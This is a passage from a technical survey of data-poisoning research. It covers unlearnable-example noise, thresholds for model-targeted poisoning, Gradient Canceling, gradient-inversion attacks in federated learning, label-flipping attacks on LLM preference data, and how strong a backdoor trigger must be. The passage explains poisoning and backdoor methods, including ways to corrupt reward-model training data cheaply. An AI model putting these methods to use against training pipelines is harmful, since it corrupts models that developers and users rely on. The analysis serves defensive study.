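| Error-maximising | 6.3% |

The TensorClog figure comes from a re-implementation by Fowl and colleagues. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, list 48.1% for the same method and say that they used the best setup from each official implementation. These papers do not reconcile the two numbers, so TensorClog's rank is uncertain.

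A more important conflict concerns error-maximising noise. Huang and colleagues also tried it, with a separate perturbation for each image, and found that the network still learned well. Fowl and colleagues do not explain the disagreement, but their other experiments suggest that it is partly due to the number of optimisation steps. With a fifth as many steps, their poisons left an accuracy of 16.5% instead of 6.3%, and a one-step attack left 76%. Huang and colleagues used less than a tenth as many steps as the full attack by Fowl and colleagues. Fowl and colleagues also admit that the version without a target class is sensitive to its random starting point, and that they report one of their better poisoned datasets.

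The class-targeted version is more dependable, especially with many classes. When every ImageNet training image was poisoned with changes of at most 8, the untargeted version lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, and the class-targeted version lowered it to 1.5%. Even with changes of at most 4, the class-targeted version lowered accuracy to 3.6%. Fowl and colleagues think the untargeted noise pushes too many images towards the same few classes.

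### How opposite signs can both do harm

In logistic regression with labels y = ±1, an example's input gradient is a negative multiple of yθ, so the sign step that lowers the loss is ε y sign(θ), and the one that raises it is −ε y sign(θ). In both cases, every example of a class receives the same pattern and the other class receives its negative, so a victim model can predict the label from the noise.

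The sign still affects what the victim learns about clean images. Suppose each pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with enough independent variation that the best linear classifier is right 97.7% of the time. The victim takes one gradient step from zero weights, which gives each pixel a weight proportional to the average of label times pixel value. The noise has size 3.

| Noise | Average of label × pixel value | Accuracy on clean images |
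|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97.7% |
| Raises the loss of a trained model | −2 | 2.3% |
| Lowers the loss of a trained model | 4 | 97.7% |
| Lowers the loss of a model with random signs | 4 for half the pixels, −2 for the rest | 74% |

The victim learns the real pattern backwards from the loss-raising noise. If the loss-lowering noise comes from a trained model, it only exaggerates the real pattern, which does no harm here. It does harm if the model it comes from relies on something else. That fits Huang and colleagues' decision to limit how long their model trains, although a deep network can go wrong in many more ways than the model in this example.

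In the example, loss-raising noise also has a minimum effective size. Below 1, it leaves every average positive and the accuracy at 97.7%, and above 1 it reverses the classifier. The change is less abrupt in real attacks. Halving the budget of untargeted error-maximising noise from 8 to 4 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 6.3% to 40.1%.

Fowl and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in deep networks. If the noise moves images of dogs towards "cat" but the images are still labelled "dog", the victim learns to associate cat features with the label "dog" and later classifies clean cats as dogs. The victim's mistakes closely matched the attacker's changes. It classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.2% of the same images without the noise.

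They then replaced the original labels with the ones that the attacker's network gave to the altered images. A new network trained on these labels reached 76% to 79% accuracy on clean test images, depending on the form of the labels. A control network trained on photographs of house numbers, also labelled by the attacker's network, reached only about 30%. The altered images therefore contain useful information about real objects, but their original labels don't match it.

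### Is the noise simply an easy feature?

Yu and colleagues proposed that all these attacks work because the noise gives the network a shortcut. A set of perturbations is linearly separable by class if a linear classifier can tell which class each one belongs to. Yu and colleagues subtracted the clean images from the poisoned ones and trained a linear classifier on the resulting noise. It fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise, 100% of the class-targeted error-maximising noise and 91.5% of the untargeted kind, compared with 49.9% of the clean images. The noise remained separable when they replaced the ReLU units in the attacker's network with smooth ones, so the piecewise linear shape of ReLU networks did not cause the separability.

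A network trained on images with error-minimising noise still has to learn the noise before its loss can vanish. It starts with random parameters and has not seen the noise, so its initial loss is about as high on poisoned images as on clean ones.

In their next experiment, Yu and colleagues made noise without using a gradient. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a hypercube, enlarged them into blocks of pixels, and added them to the images. The noise had a root-mean-square size of at most 6 per pixel value. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. This noise took seconds to make, while the optimised noise took hours. A perturbation can therefore be effective without following any network's gradient, at least when the attacker can alter the entire training set.

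One of Yu and colleagues' own tests contradicts their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack. When they did not enlarge the noise into blocks, it was still separable by design, but a victim who randomly cropped and flipped the images reached high accuracy. They suggest that neighbouring pixels in the noise need to resemble each other, as they do in photographs. That cannot be a general requirement, because Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, lowered accuracy to 10% with unsmoothed random noise that was identical for every image in a class.

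A poison does not have to be linearly separable to work, either. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) introduced noise in which a fixed rule determines each value from its neighbours. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a linear classifier could fit only 39.6% of the perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet a network trained on the poisoned images reached 13.8% accuracy. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate this noise, so it may still be an easy feature for convolutional networks. The easy-feature explanation holds if "easy" means easy for the victim's network, but then it is harder to test in advance.

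A shortcut also doesn't fully explain the effect of error-maximising noise. If the victim had learned only a meaningless pattern, it would classify about 10% of clean images correctly by chance. An accuracy of 6.3% means it has learned something real and applies it wrongly, as the relabelling test also indicates.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found further evidence of this difference. They froze the features of poisoned networks, retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images, and recorded the best accuracy from any stage of training. Features learned from error-maximising noise gave 70.0%, those from error-minimising noise gave 39.6%, and those of an untrained network gave 36.0%. Error-maximising noise mostly attaches useful features to the wrong answers, while error-minimising noise leaves the network with few useful features. Low test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a data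 owner has kept information out of a scraper's model.

They also removed from the poisoned images the directions that a linear classifier found most predictive. When every image in a class had the same error-minimising noise, this raised accuracy from 14.5% to 90.0%. With separate noise for each image, accuracy reached only 65.2%, and with error-maximising noise only 14.7%. Their classifier took whole images as input and may have missed part of the noise, so these lower accuracies don't prove that another mechanism was involved.

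A poison's effect can also depend on how long the victim trains. When the training data contained autoregressive noise or random noise shared by a class, the network learned useful features in its first passes through the data and lost them later. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that error-maximising noise does less damage if the victim trains for fewer passes. Huang and colleagues found that stopping training early could defeat random class-wide noise but not their error-minimising noise.

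### The sign rule that remains

The influence formula does impose a sign on each coordinate, since the best ℓ∞ change for raising a test loss is δ = −ε sign(JᵀH⁻¹g). Writing q for the example's own input gradient, the change in its loss under the old model is then

q·δ = −ε q·sign(JᵀH⁻¹g),

which can be positive or negative.

The points (1, 1) and (2, 3) give an example of each. The second point's input gradient is 1.4 × (2.8 − 3) = −0.28, so increasing x lowers that point's own loss. Increasing x also lowers θ, at a rate of 0.52, because the point's mixed derivative is 2.6 and H is 2.5.

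| Test point | Move that raises the test loss | Test loss after retraining | Second point's own loss under the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x from 2 to 1.9 | rises from 0.080 to 0.103 | rises from 0.020 to 0.058 |
| (1, 2) | x from 2 to 2.1 | rises from 0.180 to 0.212 | falls from 0.020 to 0.002 |

Both attackers change the same training point to increase a test loss, and only the test label differs. The attacker's goal therefore does not determine whether the poison raises or lowers the training point's own loss.

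Error-minimising and error-maximising noise can both do harm, even though reversing a perturbation reverses its effect to first order. The two kinds of noise are not exact negatives, because they come from different models, and altering every image moves the victim model's parameters much too far for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

"Raise" and "lower" refer only to the loss on the model that the attacker used to make the noise. Once the victim has finished training, the victim's model has a low loss on the altered images in both cases.

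### When some of the data stay clean

The damage nearly disappears when a small part of the training set is clean. Yu and colleagues compared networks trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images with networks trained on the clean part alone.

| Share of training images poisoned | Clean part alone | With error-minimising images | With error-maximising images | With synthetic-noise images |
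|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 19.9% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

With error-maximising noise in 90% of the images, accuracy was 85.3%. It would have been about 15% if the loss of accuracy were proportional to the poison fraction. The higher accuracy is expected under the shortcut explanation, because the network cannot use the noise to fit the clean images and has to learn the real features as well.

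The poisoned images are then nearly useless to the victim but do little damage. That may be enough for an owner who only wants to keep others from benefiting from the data, but it is not enough for an attacker who wants to ruin a model trained mostly on other people's images. The metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues did far more damage with a much smaller share of the images, but its perturbations were not small.

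The share of each class that is poisoned matters more than the share of the whole training set. When Yu and colleagues put error-minimising noise on every image of one CIFAR-10 class, about a tenth of the training set, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4% while the other classes stayed at 94.6%. Huang and colleagues similarly poisoned the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained network recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. Fowl and colleagues reduced the recognition rate for the poisoned people to 8% with class-targeted error-maximising noise.

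This protection requires the owner to alter every photograph of the person that the victim might use. Its effect is also narrower than the recognition figures suggest. Huang and colleagues found that their network could still determine fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from photographs of everyone else.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) departs from the pattern in the table. It reports 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on only a clean half of the training set, but 69.7% when unlearnable examples were added. Older kinds of noise barely changed accuracy when half the data was clean. If the new perturbations are as small as the old ones, this is a considerable advance, because the poisoned images would harm even a model that had plenty of clean data.

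Other work suggests that the protection is fragile. Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 84% and 87% for every kind of small perturbation that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, including the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which its designers had optimised to withstand this defence. Unlearnable examples are also vulnerable to pretraining, which is the subject of *When Priors Backfire* (2026). A pretrained network already has useful features, so it probably relies less on any shortcut the noise offers. The owner cannot change a photograph after someone has copied it, so the noise also has to work against future training methods.

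## Which models can poisoned data produce, and how much of it is needed?

Most of the attacks above start from a budget and look for the most harmful change within it. Researchers have also started from a chosen set of parameters and asked whether any poisoned data could make the victim's training end there. The answer depends on which parameter gradients a training example can produce, and the example's label rules out many of them.

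### What a fixed label rules out

In logistic regression, an example with input x and label +1 has the loss log(1 + exp(−θ·x)). Its parameter gradient is

−r x, with r = 1/(1 + exp(θ·x)),

where r is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Since r is always positive, the gradient is a negative multiple of x, and a step of gradient descent adds some amount of x to the parameters. With the label −1 it subtracts some amount of x. The current parameters affect only the amount.

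If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, an image's label determines the sign of its effect on every weight. An image labelled +1 can raise a weight or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. An attacker who wants a lower weight must either use the label −1 or weaken the upward push from existing examples. Darkening the corresponding pixel in those examples usually weakens that push.

The last layer of a softmax classifier, which turns scores into class probabilities, follows a similar rule. Let z be the input to that layer and pₖ the probability of class k. The gradient with respect to the weights of class k is (pₖ − 1)z if k is the example's label, and pₖz otherwise. Suppose the model gives a photograph labelled "dog" probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for horse. The photograph then contributes −0.3z to the gradient for the dog weights, 0.2z for the cat weights and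 0.1z for the horse weights.

In many networks, z comes from ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. Training on a photograph labelled "dog" then cannot lower a last-layer weight for dogs or raise one for cats, however the attacker alters its pixels. This restriction doesn't apply to earlier layers, because their gradients also depend on the weights of later layers, which can be positive or negative.

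### The threshold for a chosen model

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much poison a chosen model requires. Here the attacker adds examples to the clean data instead of altering existing ones. Write w for the parameters that the attacker wants, u for the average parameter gradient of the clean examples at w, and v for that of the poisons. Let β be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Training can settle at w only if the two gradients cancel:

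u + βv = 0.

Taking the inner product with w gives w·u + β w·v = 0. If w·u is positive, the poisoned points have to make w·v negative, and logistic regression limits how negative w·v can be.

To find the limit, reverse the sign of every input labelled −1 and relabel it +1, which leaves the loss unchanged. A poison x then has the gradient −rx. Writing t for w·x, its inner product with w is

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

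When t is close to zero, this is small because t is small. When t is large, the model already classifies the poison confidently, so the gradient almost vanishes. The minimum lies between these extremes, where eᵗ(t − 1) = 1. This gives t ≈ 1.2785 and a minimum of 1 − t, or about −0.2785. An average over many poisons can't be lower than the lowest possible value for one, so

β ≥ w·u / 0.2785.

For example, if w·u is 0.0557, the attacker needs at least 20% as many poisons as clean examples, or a sixth of the combined training set. If w·u is zero or negative, the threshold is zero. The poisons then need a positive w·v, which the attacker can make as large as they like by using misclassified poisons.

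Lu and colleagues also prove the converse for linear classifiers with unrestricted inputs. When w·u is positive, an attacker who meets the threshold can make w a stationary point using copies of a single poison. The poison lies along the direction of u, so its gradient points the opposite way, and the attacker adjusts the poison's length until the two gradients cancel. Because the loss is convex, the stationary point is also a minimum.

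In linear regression with a squared loss, an arbitrarily small share of poisoned data can produce any model, provided the attacker may use extreme values. This is because an example's gradient, (w·x − y)x, can have any inner product with w.

The threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, and another model with the same errors may need much less poison. For example, if a classifier has a single parameter w and every clean example has input 1 and label +1, then every negative w misclassifies all the clean examples.

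| Chosen w | Threshold for β | Poison input at the threshold | β needed if poisons can be no larger than clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | −1.28 | 272% |
| −0.1 | 19% | −12.8 | 111% |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 | 101% |

The attacker can lower the threshold as far as they like by shrinking w towards zero, but the poisons become enormous. The same trade-off between number and size lets a single very large input plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. If the poisons can be no larger than the clean inputs, the attacker needs more than one poison per clean example whenever w is negative. A bound on the number of poisons is therefore of little use without a bound on their size.

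### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues turned the stationary-point condition into an attack, Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the poisons to minimise

½ ‖u + βv‖₂².

The researchers first obtained the parameters w by overwriting some of a trained model's parameters with harmful values, without using any poisoned data. To make the poisons, they copied random clean examples and changed the inputs but kept the labels. They then retrained the model on the clean and poisoned data together. Unlike gradient matching with a cosine, their poisoning objective accounts for the length of the poison gradient as well as its direction.

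An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), reports the following accuracy losses, in percentage points. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Poison percentages are relative to the clean training set.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Parameters overwritten directly | Gradient Canceling, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 10% poison | Gradient matching, 10% poison |
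|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 8.1 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 3.8 |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| 34-layer ResNet, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 7.7 |

Gradient Canceling did more damage than gradient matching in every row, but its perturbations were not small, and the poisons could even fall outside the range of the training data. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the loss fell from 63.8 points to 26.8 for logistic regression with 10% poison, and from 20.1 to 12.5 for the convolutional network.

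The experiments give less support for using the threshold to predict damage. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an attacker who meets it may still be unable to reach w. The constant is 0.2785 for two classes, but about 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200. Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant for all five models because they found the result more indicative, and obtained thresholds between 98% and 248%. With the correct constants, the proven thresholds are between about 10% and 63%.

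For logistic regression on MNIST, the proven threshold is about 29%. With 10% poison, the retrained model lost 63.8 points, compared with 70.9 when the parameters were overwritten. The theorem only rules out reaching the exact parameters w below the threshold, so retraining must have found different parameters that were nearly as harmful.

For deep networks, the threshold depends only on the last layer. The gradients of the earlier layers must also cancel, and the theorem does not establish when they can. Even if every gradient cancels, w may not be a minimum, and training from random parameters may converge to a different point.

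### Can poisoned data imitate any gradient?

In federated learning, users keep their data and send gradients to a central server. A malicious user can therefore send a gradient that no training example would produce. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in one convex setting, data poisoning and this gradient attack can produce the same models, although the gradient attack looks much more powerful.

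In this setting, every user has a local model and helps train a shared one. A penalty keeps the local models close to the shared model. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, the server uses a constant step size, and any user who provides enough honest data will get a local model arbitrarily close to the one they prefer. Under these assumptions, a malicious user can steer the shared model to a chosen target with gradients that converge over time if and only if the user can bring it arbitrarily close to that target by providing a dataset.

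The proof converts the gradients into a local model and the local model into data. Suppose there are ten users, each local model is one number, and the penalty is its squared distance from the shared model. The shared model is then the average of the local ones. If nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at 0, an attacker who wants a shared model of 1 needs a local model of 10. The attacker can get the same effect by sending a suitable false gradient at every step, or by labeling many inputs according to the model 10, training on them honestly and sending the resulting gradients.

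Farhadkhani and colleagues note that this poisoning is harder to detect, since the attacker can show the dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. The theorem gives no minimum amount of poison and allows the attacker as much data as necessary, with any inputs and labels. This is consistent with the threshold of Lu and colleagues, because the attacker's examples here determine only the attacker's own local model and do not compete with each clean example individually.

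In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested whether data can imitate malicious gradients in neural networks, where the theorem does not apply. They used gradient inversion, which privacy researchers use to reconstruct a training example from its gradient. Unlike the gradients in that setting, a malicious gradient may not come from any example. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most gradients have no image that produces them exactly.

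The attacker in these experiments has unusually close access to training. Before every step, the attacker sees the current parameters and creates new poisons for the next batch, whereas most poisoners must prepare their data once, before training starts. The attacker also knows the training algorithm and has other data from the same distribution, but does not have the clean examples in the batch.

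Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients on a small convolutional network. The first reverses the training direction, the second is meant to stop progress by making the combined gradient perpendicular to the honest one, and the third shifts each coordinate of the honest gradient by a multiple of its usual spread. With a malicious share of 1%, all three held accuracy at about 10%, the level of guessing, when the attacker sent gradients directly. When the attacker had to send images at the same share, the first two slowed training only slightly, but the third made three of four runs diverge under plain gradient descent.

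Very little poison per batch can therefore ruin a network, but this depends on the optimiser as well as the attacker's access. None of the attacks reduced accuracy to the level of guessing when the network was trained with Adam, which rescales the gradients. Even when 20% of every batch was poison, the network reached a best accuracy of 61% to 63% after 17 to 34 passes, compared with 67% after four passes on clean data.

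The attack's effectiveness also depended on the perturbation budget. In the 1% result, the poisons had to be valid images but did not have to resemble anything in the dataset. The attack was less effective when they had to stay very close to real images. The result does not contradict the threshold of Lu and colleagues, which applies to a fixed training set and a model that further training would not change. In the successful runs, the poisons changed at every step and the model never stopped changing.

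### The smallest harmful change to the parameters

A harmful model need not be far from the clean one, because the direction of the parameter change evidently matters a great deal. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, an earlier poisoning attack with 3% poison changed the parameters of the MNIST logistic regression by 2.45 times their original size but lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Directly changing the parameters by no more than their original size lowered accuracy by 70.9 points.

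Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a specified output. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score γ higher than its closest rival. This lead is the margin. If z is the input to the last layer, the cheapest way to produce a tie there is to lower the correct class's weights by γz/(2‖z‖₂²) and raise the rival's by the same amount. The whole change has size

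γ / (√2 ‖z‖₂).

With a margin of 2 and ‖z‖₂ = 10, this is about 0.14. In a two-class network, training on the same input with the wrong label pushes the last layer in exactly this direction. A mislabelled copy of the target is therefore the most efficient poison for that layer, at least when only that layer changes.

For earlier layers, the formula gives the smallest change that produces one particular set of scores, chosen by the user. A different set with the same winning class may require a smaller change. The derivation also assumes that the later layers are invertible near the relevant values. To test the formula, Evans and Tanner trained the weights of a five-layer network to change its answer for one input, altering one layer at a time and penalising large changes. Every successful change was larger than the theoretical minimum. The closest was in the fourth layer, where the change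 was 0.110 and the minimum was 0.104.

They also give a bound that covers changes to all the layers at once. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the scores in the parameters, so that the scores move by at most L times the distance the parameters move. Overturning the answer requires the difference between two scores to change by at least γ. That difference changes by at most √2 times the length of the change in the scores, so

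‖Δθ‖₂ ≥ γ / (√2 L).

If only the last layer changes, L is ‖z‖₂ and the bound is exact. In a deep network, the bound can be far too low. Evans and Tanner pruned an 18-layer ResNet by setting a growing share of its weights to zero, and tracked its prediction for one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the bound was 0.0032. The prediction did not change until the weights had moved by 0.091, nearly 30 times as far. Evans and Tanner estimated L from the slope at the original parameters, but a strict guarantee would need a value that holds all the way from the original parameters to the new ones.

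### A lower bound on the perturbation

If the training loss is strongly convex, a lower bound on the change in the parameters implies a lower bound on the amount of poison. The following derivation is original to this report and combines Evans and Tanner's bound with a standard argument about convex functions.

Suppose the attacker alters P of the N training examples, moving each by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. Let θ₀ minimise the clean training loss and θ₁ minimise the poisoned one. If the clean loss is strongly convex with constant m, its gradients at any two sets of parameters differ by at least m times the distance between them. Let B be the largest factor by which the mixed derivative J at θ₁ can multiply the length of a change to an example, at any point between the example's original and altered versions.

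The poisoned loss has zero gradient at θ₁. The clean loss may not, but the two losses differ only in the altered examples, so the clean gradient there has length at most (P/N)Bε. Because the clean gradient is zero at θ₀, its length at θ₁ is also at least m‖θ₁ − θ₀‖₂. Therefore

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖₂ ≤ (P/N) Bε / m.

To change the model's answer on an input with margin γ, the parameters have to move by at least γ/(√2 L). Combining the two inequalities gives

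(P/N) ε ≥ mγ / (√2 L B).

The left-hand side is the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned, times the size of each perturbation. With m = 0.1, γ = 1, L = 1 and B = 2, this product must be at least 0.035. An attacker who can move each example by 0.5 therefore has to alter at least 7% of them, and one who can move each by 0.1 has to alter at least 35%. An attacker who can move each by less than 0.035 cannot change the answer even by altering every example.

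The influence formula also gives an effect proportional to the poison fraction times ε, but only to first order. This bound holds for large changes too, if its constants are valid throughout the change. In the two-point fit from the first section, where m is 2.5, moving the second input from 2 to 1.9 shifts the parameter by 0.041. The parameter inequality allows at most 0.043, so it can be nearly tight.

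The bound is weaker when the budget limits each pixel separately. With d input coordinates, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 change of up to ε√d, so the minimum falls by a factor of √d, which is about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Frozen layers can also magnify the changes and make B very large, as in Koh and Liang's experiment, so the minimum can be tiny even for a convex problem.

The derivation does not cover deep networks. Their training losses have directions of negative curvature that the usual regularisation is too weak to offset, so no positive m exists. Even without poison, two training runs can end at distant parameters, so the distance between θ₀ and θ₁ is a poor measure of what the attacker did. L and B are also a problem, because the slopes of a network can grow without limit as its weights grow. A local estimate of L and B, like the one in the pruning experiment, applies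 only if the poisoned model stays nearby.

### When the attacker can change only labels

An attacker cannot change a label slightly, so one who can change only labels has to minimise the number of flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for the preference data that developers use to train language models. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A malicious annotator can reverse the mark but cannot edit the answers.

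Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the simplest version, an existing language model converts each answer into a fixed list of n features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training the weights is then logistic regression on φ, the difference between the two answers' features. Flipping a label changes the comparison's parameter gradient from −rφ to (1 − r)φ, where r is the probability the model gives to the flipped label. The change is exactly φ, whatever the current weights are.

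Because of this, two sets of flips that make the same total change to the gradient produce the same reward model. Suppose there is only one feature, and three comparisons have differences of 1, 1 and 2. An attacker who planned to flip the first two can get the same model by flipping only the third.

With N comparisons, let Φ be the n × N matrix of feature differences and a the list of changes in label probability that some existing attack makes. The cheapest equivalent attack ζ solves:

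minimise ‖ζ‖₁ subject to Φζ = Φa,

with every probability staying between 0 and 1. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. When N is much larger than n, many different ζ satisfy the constraint, and some are usually cheaper than a.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cost, using the same dual-norm argument that gave the smallest adversarial change. Let b be the part of a that lies in the span of the rows of Φ. Every valid ζ has the same inner product with b, namely ‖b‖₂², and that inner product cannot exceed ‖b‖∞‖ζ‖₁. The cost is therefore at least

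‖b‖₂² / ‖b‖∞.

In the example with three comparisons, a is (−1, −1, 0), b is (−1/3, −1/3, −2/3) and the bound is exactly one flip. In general, the solution may contain fractions of a flip. An attacker can produce some of these fractions if several annotators label each comparison. Otherwise, the attacker has to round them, which changes the resulting model slightly.

The researchers then applied this method to an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. The victim trained the entire language model with direct preference optimisation, so the features changed during training and the calculation was only approximate.

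| Preference data and model | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

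The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, there was no saving when the model had more features than there were training examples. This agrees with the theory, because a small dataset leaves few interchangeable sets of flips.

However, the method did not always preserve the attack's effect. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it removed 30% of the flips but also about half of the increase in length. Flipping fewer labels in the original attack might have preserved more of that increase. The two Llama results on the same data are too noisy to show whether the method preserved the effect, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points for the original attack. The clearest reduction in flips without an apparent loss of effect was about 11%, for Llama-2-7b on PKU-SafeRLHF.

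## How strong must a backdoor pattern be, and does it show in the model's gradients?

A backdoor attacker chooses how strong to make the pattern and how many training examples carry it. In linear regression, simple formulas show how these two choices affect the trained model and how much of the pattern a defender could find in the model's input gradient.

### A regression model with a planted pattern

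Granziol and Flynn study a model with n training examples of p coordinates each. The coordinates are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the examples are labeled −1 and half +1, independently of the inputs. As before, the attacker adds a pattern to a fraction f of all the examples and flips their labels from −1 to +1. The pattern is av, where a is its strength and v is a fixed vector of length 1. The victim then fits weights β by least squares, usually with a penalty of λ‖β‖².

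Because the labels are random, a model trained on clean data predicts the positive class half the time, whether or not the input carries the pattern. Any success rate above 50% is therefore due to the poison.

When n is much larger than p, the weights follow from two averages. The poisoned examples contribute af along v to the average of label times input, while the clean ones contribute nothing. The poisoned examples also raise the average squared input along v from 1 to 1 + a²f. Without a penalty, least squares divides the first average by the second:

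β·v = af / (1 + a²f).

A new input carrying the pattern therefore has an average prediction of

a²f / (1 + a²f).

This is half the value that Granziol and Flynn published, which is quoted in the first section. They write each poisoned example's new label as its old label plus 2. Every poisoned example had the old label −1, so the old labels contribute −af along v, but Granziol and Flynn argue that they cancel because half are +1 and half are −1. The published average also approaches 2 as the pattern gets stronger, even though the model is fitting a label of 1. Their separate formula for the length of β is correct, and it agrees with the halved value when p/n is small. The trade-off in the first section between the pattern's strength and the number of poisoned examples still holds, because both versions depend only on a²f.

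Granziol and Flynn's Proposition 4.1 covers the harder case in which p and n grow together in a fixed ratio. The prediction for a new input carrying the pattern is then normally distributed with variance ‖β‖². Most of this variance is noise from fitting random labels with many coordinates.

For example, with f = 0.05, p/n = 0.5 and no penalty, the variance is close to 1. The published average gives a success rate of about 63% for a pattern of strength 2 and 87% for one of strength 5. The halved average gives 57% and 71%, and even an infinitely strong pattern would succeed only about 85% of the time because the noise remains. Having ten training examples per coordinate instead of two reduces the noise and raises the halved average's rates for strengths 2 and 5 to 69% and 95%.

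A stronger penalty reduces β·v, but it can still help the attacker because it also reduces the noise. Granziol and Flynn found that the attack's success tended to increase with the penalty when p/n ≈ 0.013 (the ratio for the MNIST digits) and the poison fraction was about 1%. They saw a similar effect in a deep network on CIFAR-10, where weaker regularisation made small amounts of poison less effective.

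### How visible is the pattern in the gradient?

For the squared loss, the input gradient is a multiple of β and the input Hessian is a multiple of ββᵀ, so both point along β at every input. In Proposition 4.3, β·u approaches a constant times v·u for any fixed direction u. The constant is β·v, so the published value again needs halving. The weight goes to zero in any fixed direction perpendicular to the pattern.

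Even so, β can be nearly perpendicular to v. With a = 2 in the example above, β has length 1 but its component along v is only 0.083. The rest of β is noise spread over all p coordinates. If p is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, the noise in any one direction is typically about 0.018. The component along v is 4.6 times as large, so it is easy to see for someone who knows which direction to check.

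The pattern is harder to detect for a defender who doesn't already know it. If the pattern covers four pixels equally, each gets a weight of 0.042, or 2.3 times the typical noise. More than sixty of the 3,072 pixels would have weights at least that large by chance. Real images have more structure than this random data, but the example shows that a trigger can be present in a gradient without being identifiable from it.

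### When a stronger pattern works less well

The component β·v does not keep rising with the strength of the pattern. Its derivative with respect to a is zero when a²f = 1, so it peaks at

a = 1/√f,

where it equals √f/2. For f = 0.05, the peak is at a strength of 4.47. A stronger pattern needs less weight to produce a prediction of 1, so beyond this point the victim's training gives it less. The average prediction still rises, because the formula assumes that the pattern in the new input is as strong as the one in the training data.

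The attacker may have to use a weaker pattern after training than during it. For example, the attacker can edit training images freely but may have only a small sticker to put on a real stop sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore keep the test pattern fixed and vary only the training pattern. The table shows the difference this makes in the regression model, using the halved formula with f = 0.05 and p/n = 0.5.

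| Strength in training | β·v | Success with a test pattern of strength 2 | Success with a test pattern as strong as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 57% | 57% |
| 4.47 | 0.112 | 59% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 57% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 54% | 84% |

When the test pattern is fixed, the attacker gains nothing by making the training pattern stronger than the value at which β·v peaks. Training patterns of strength 2 and 10 give the same β·v, so the weaker one is as effective and changes the data less.

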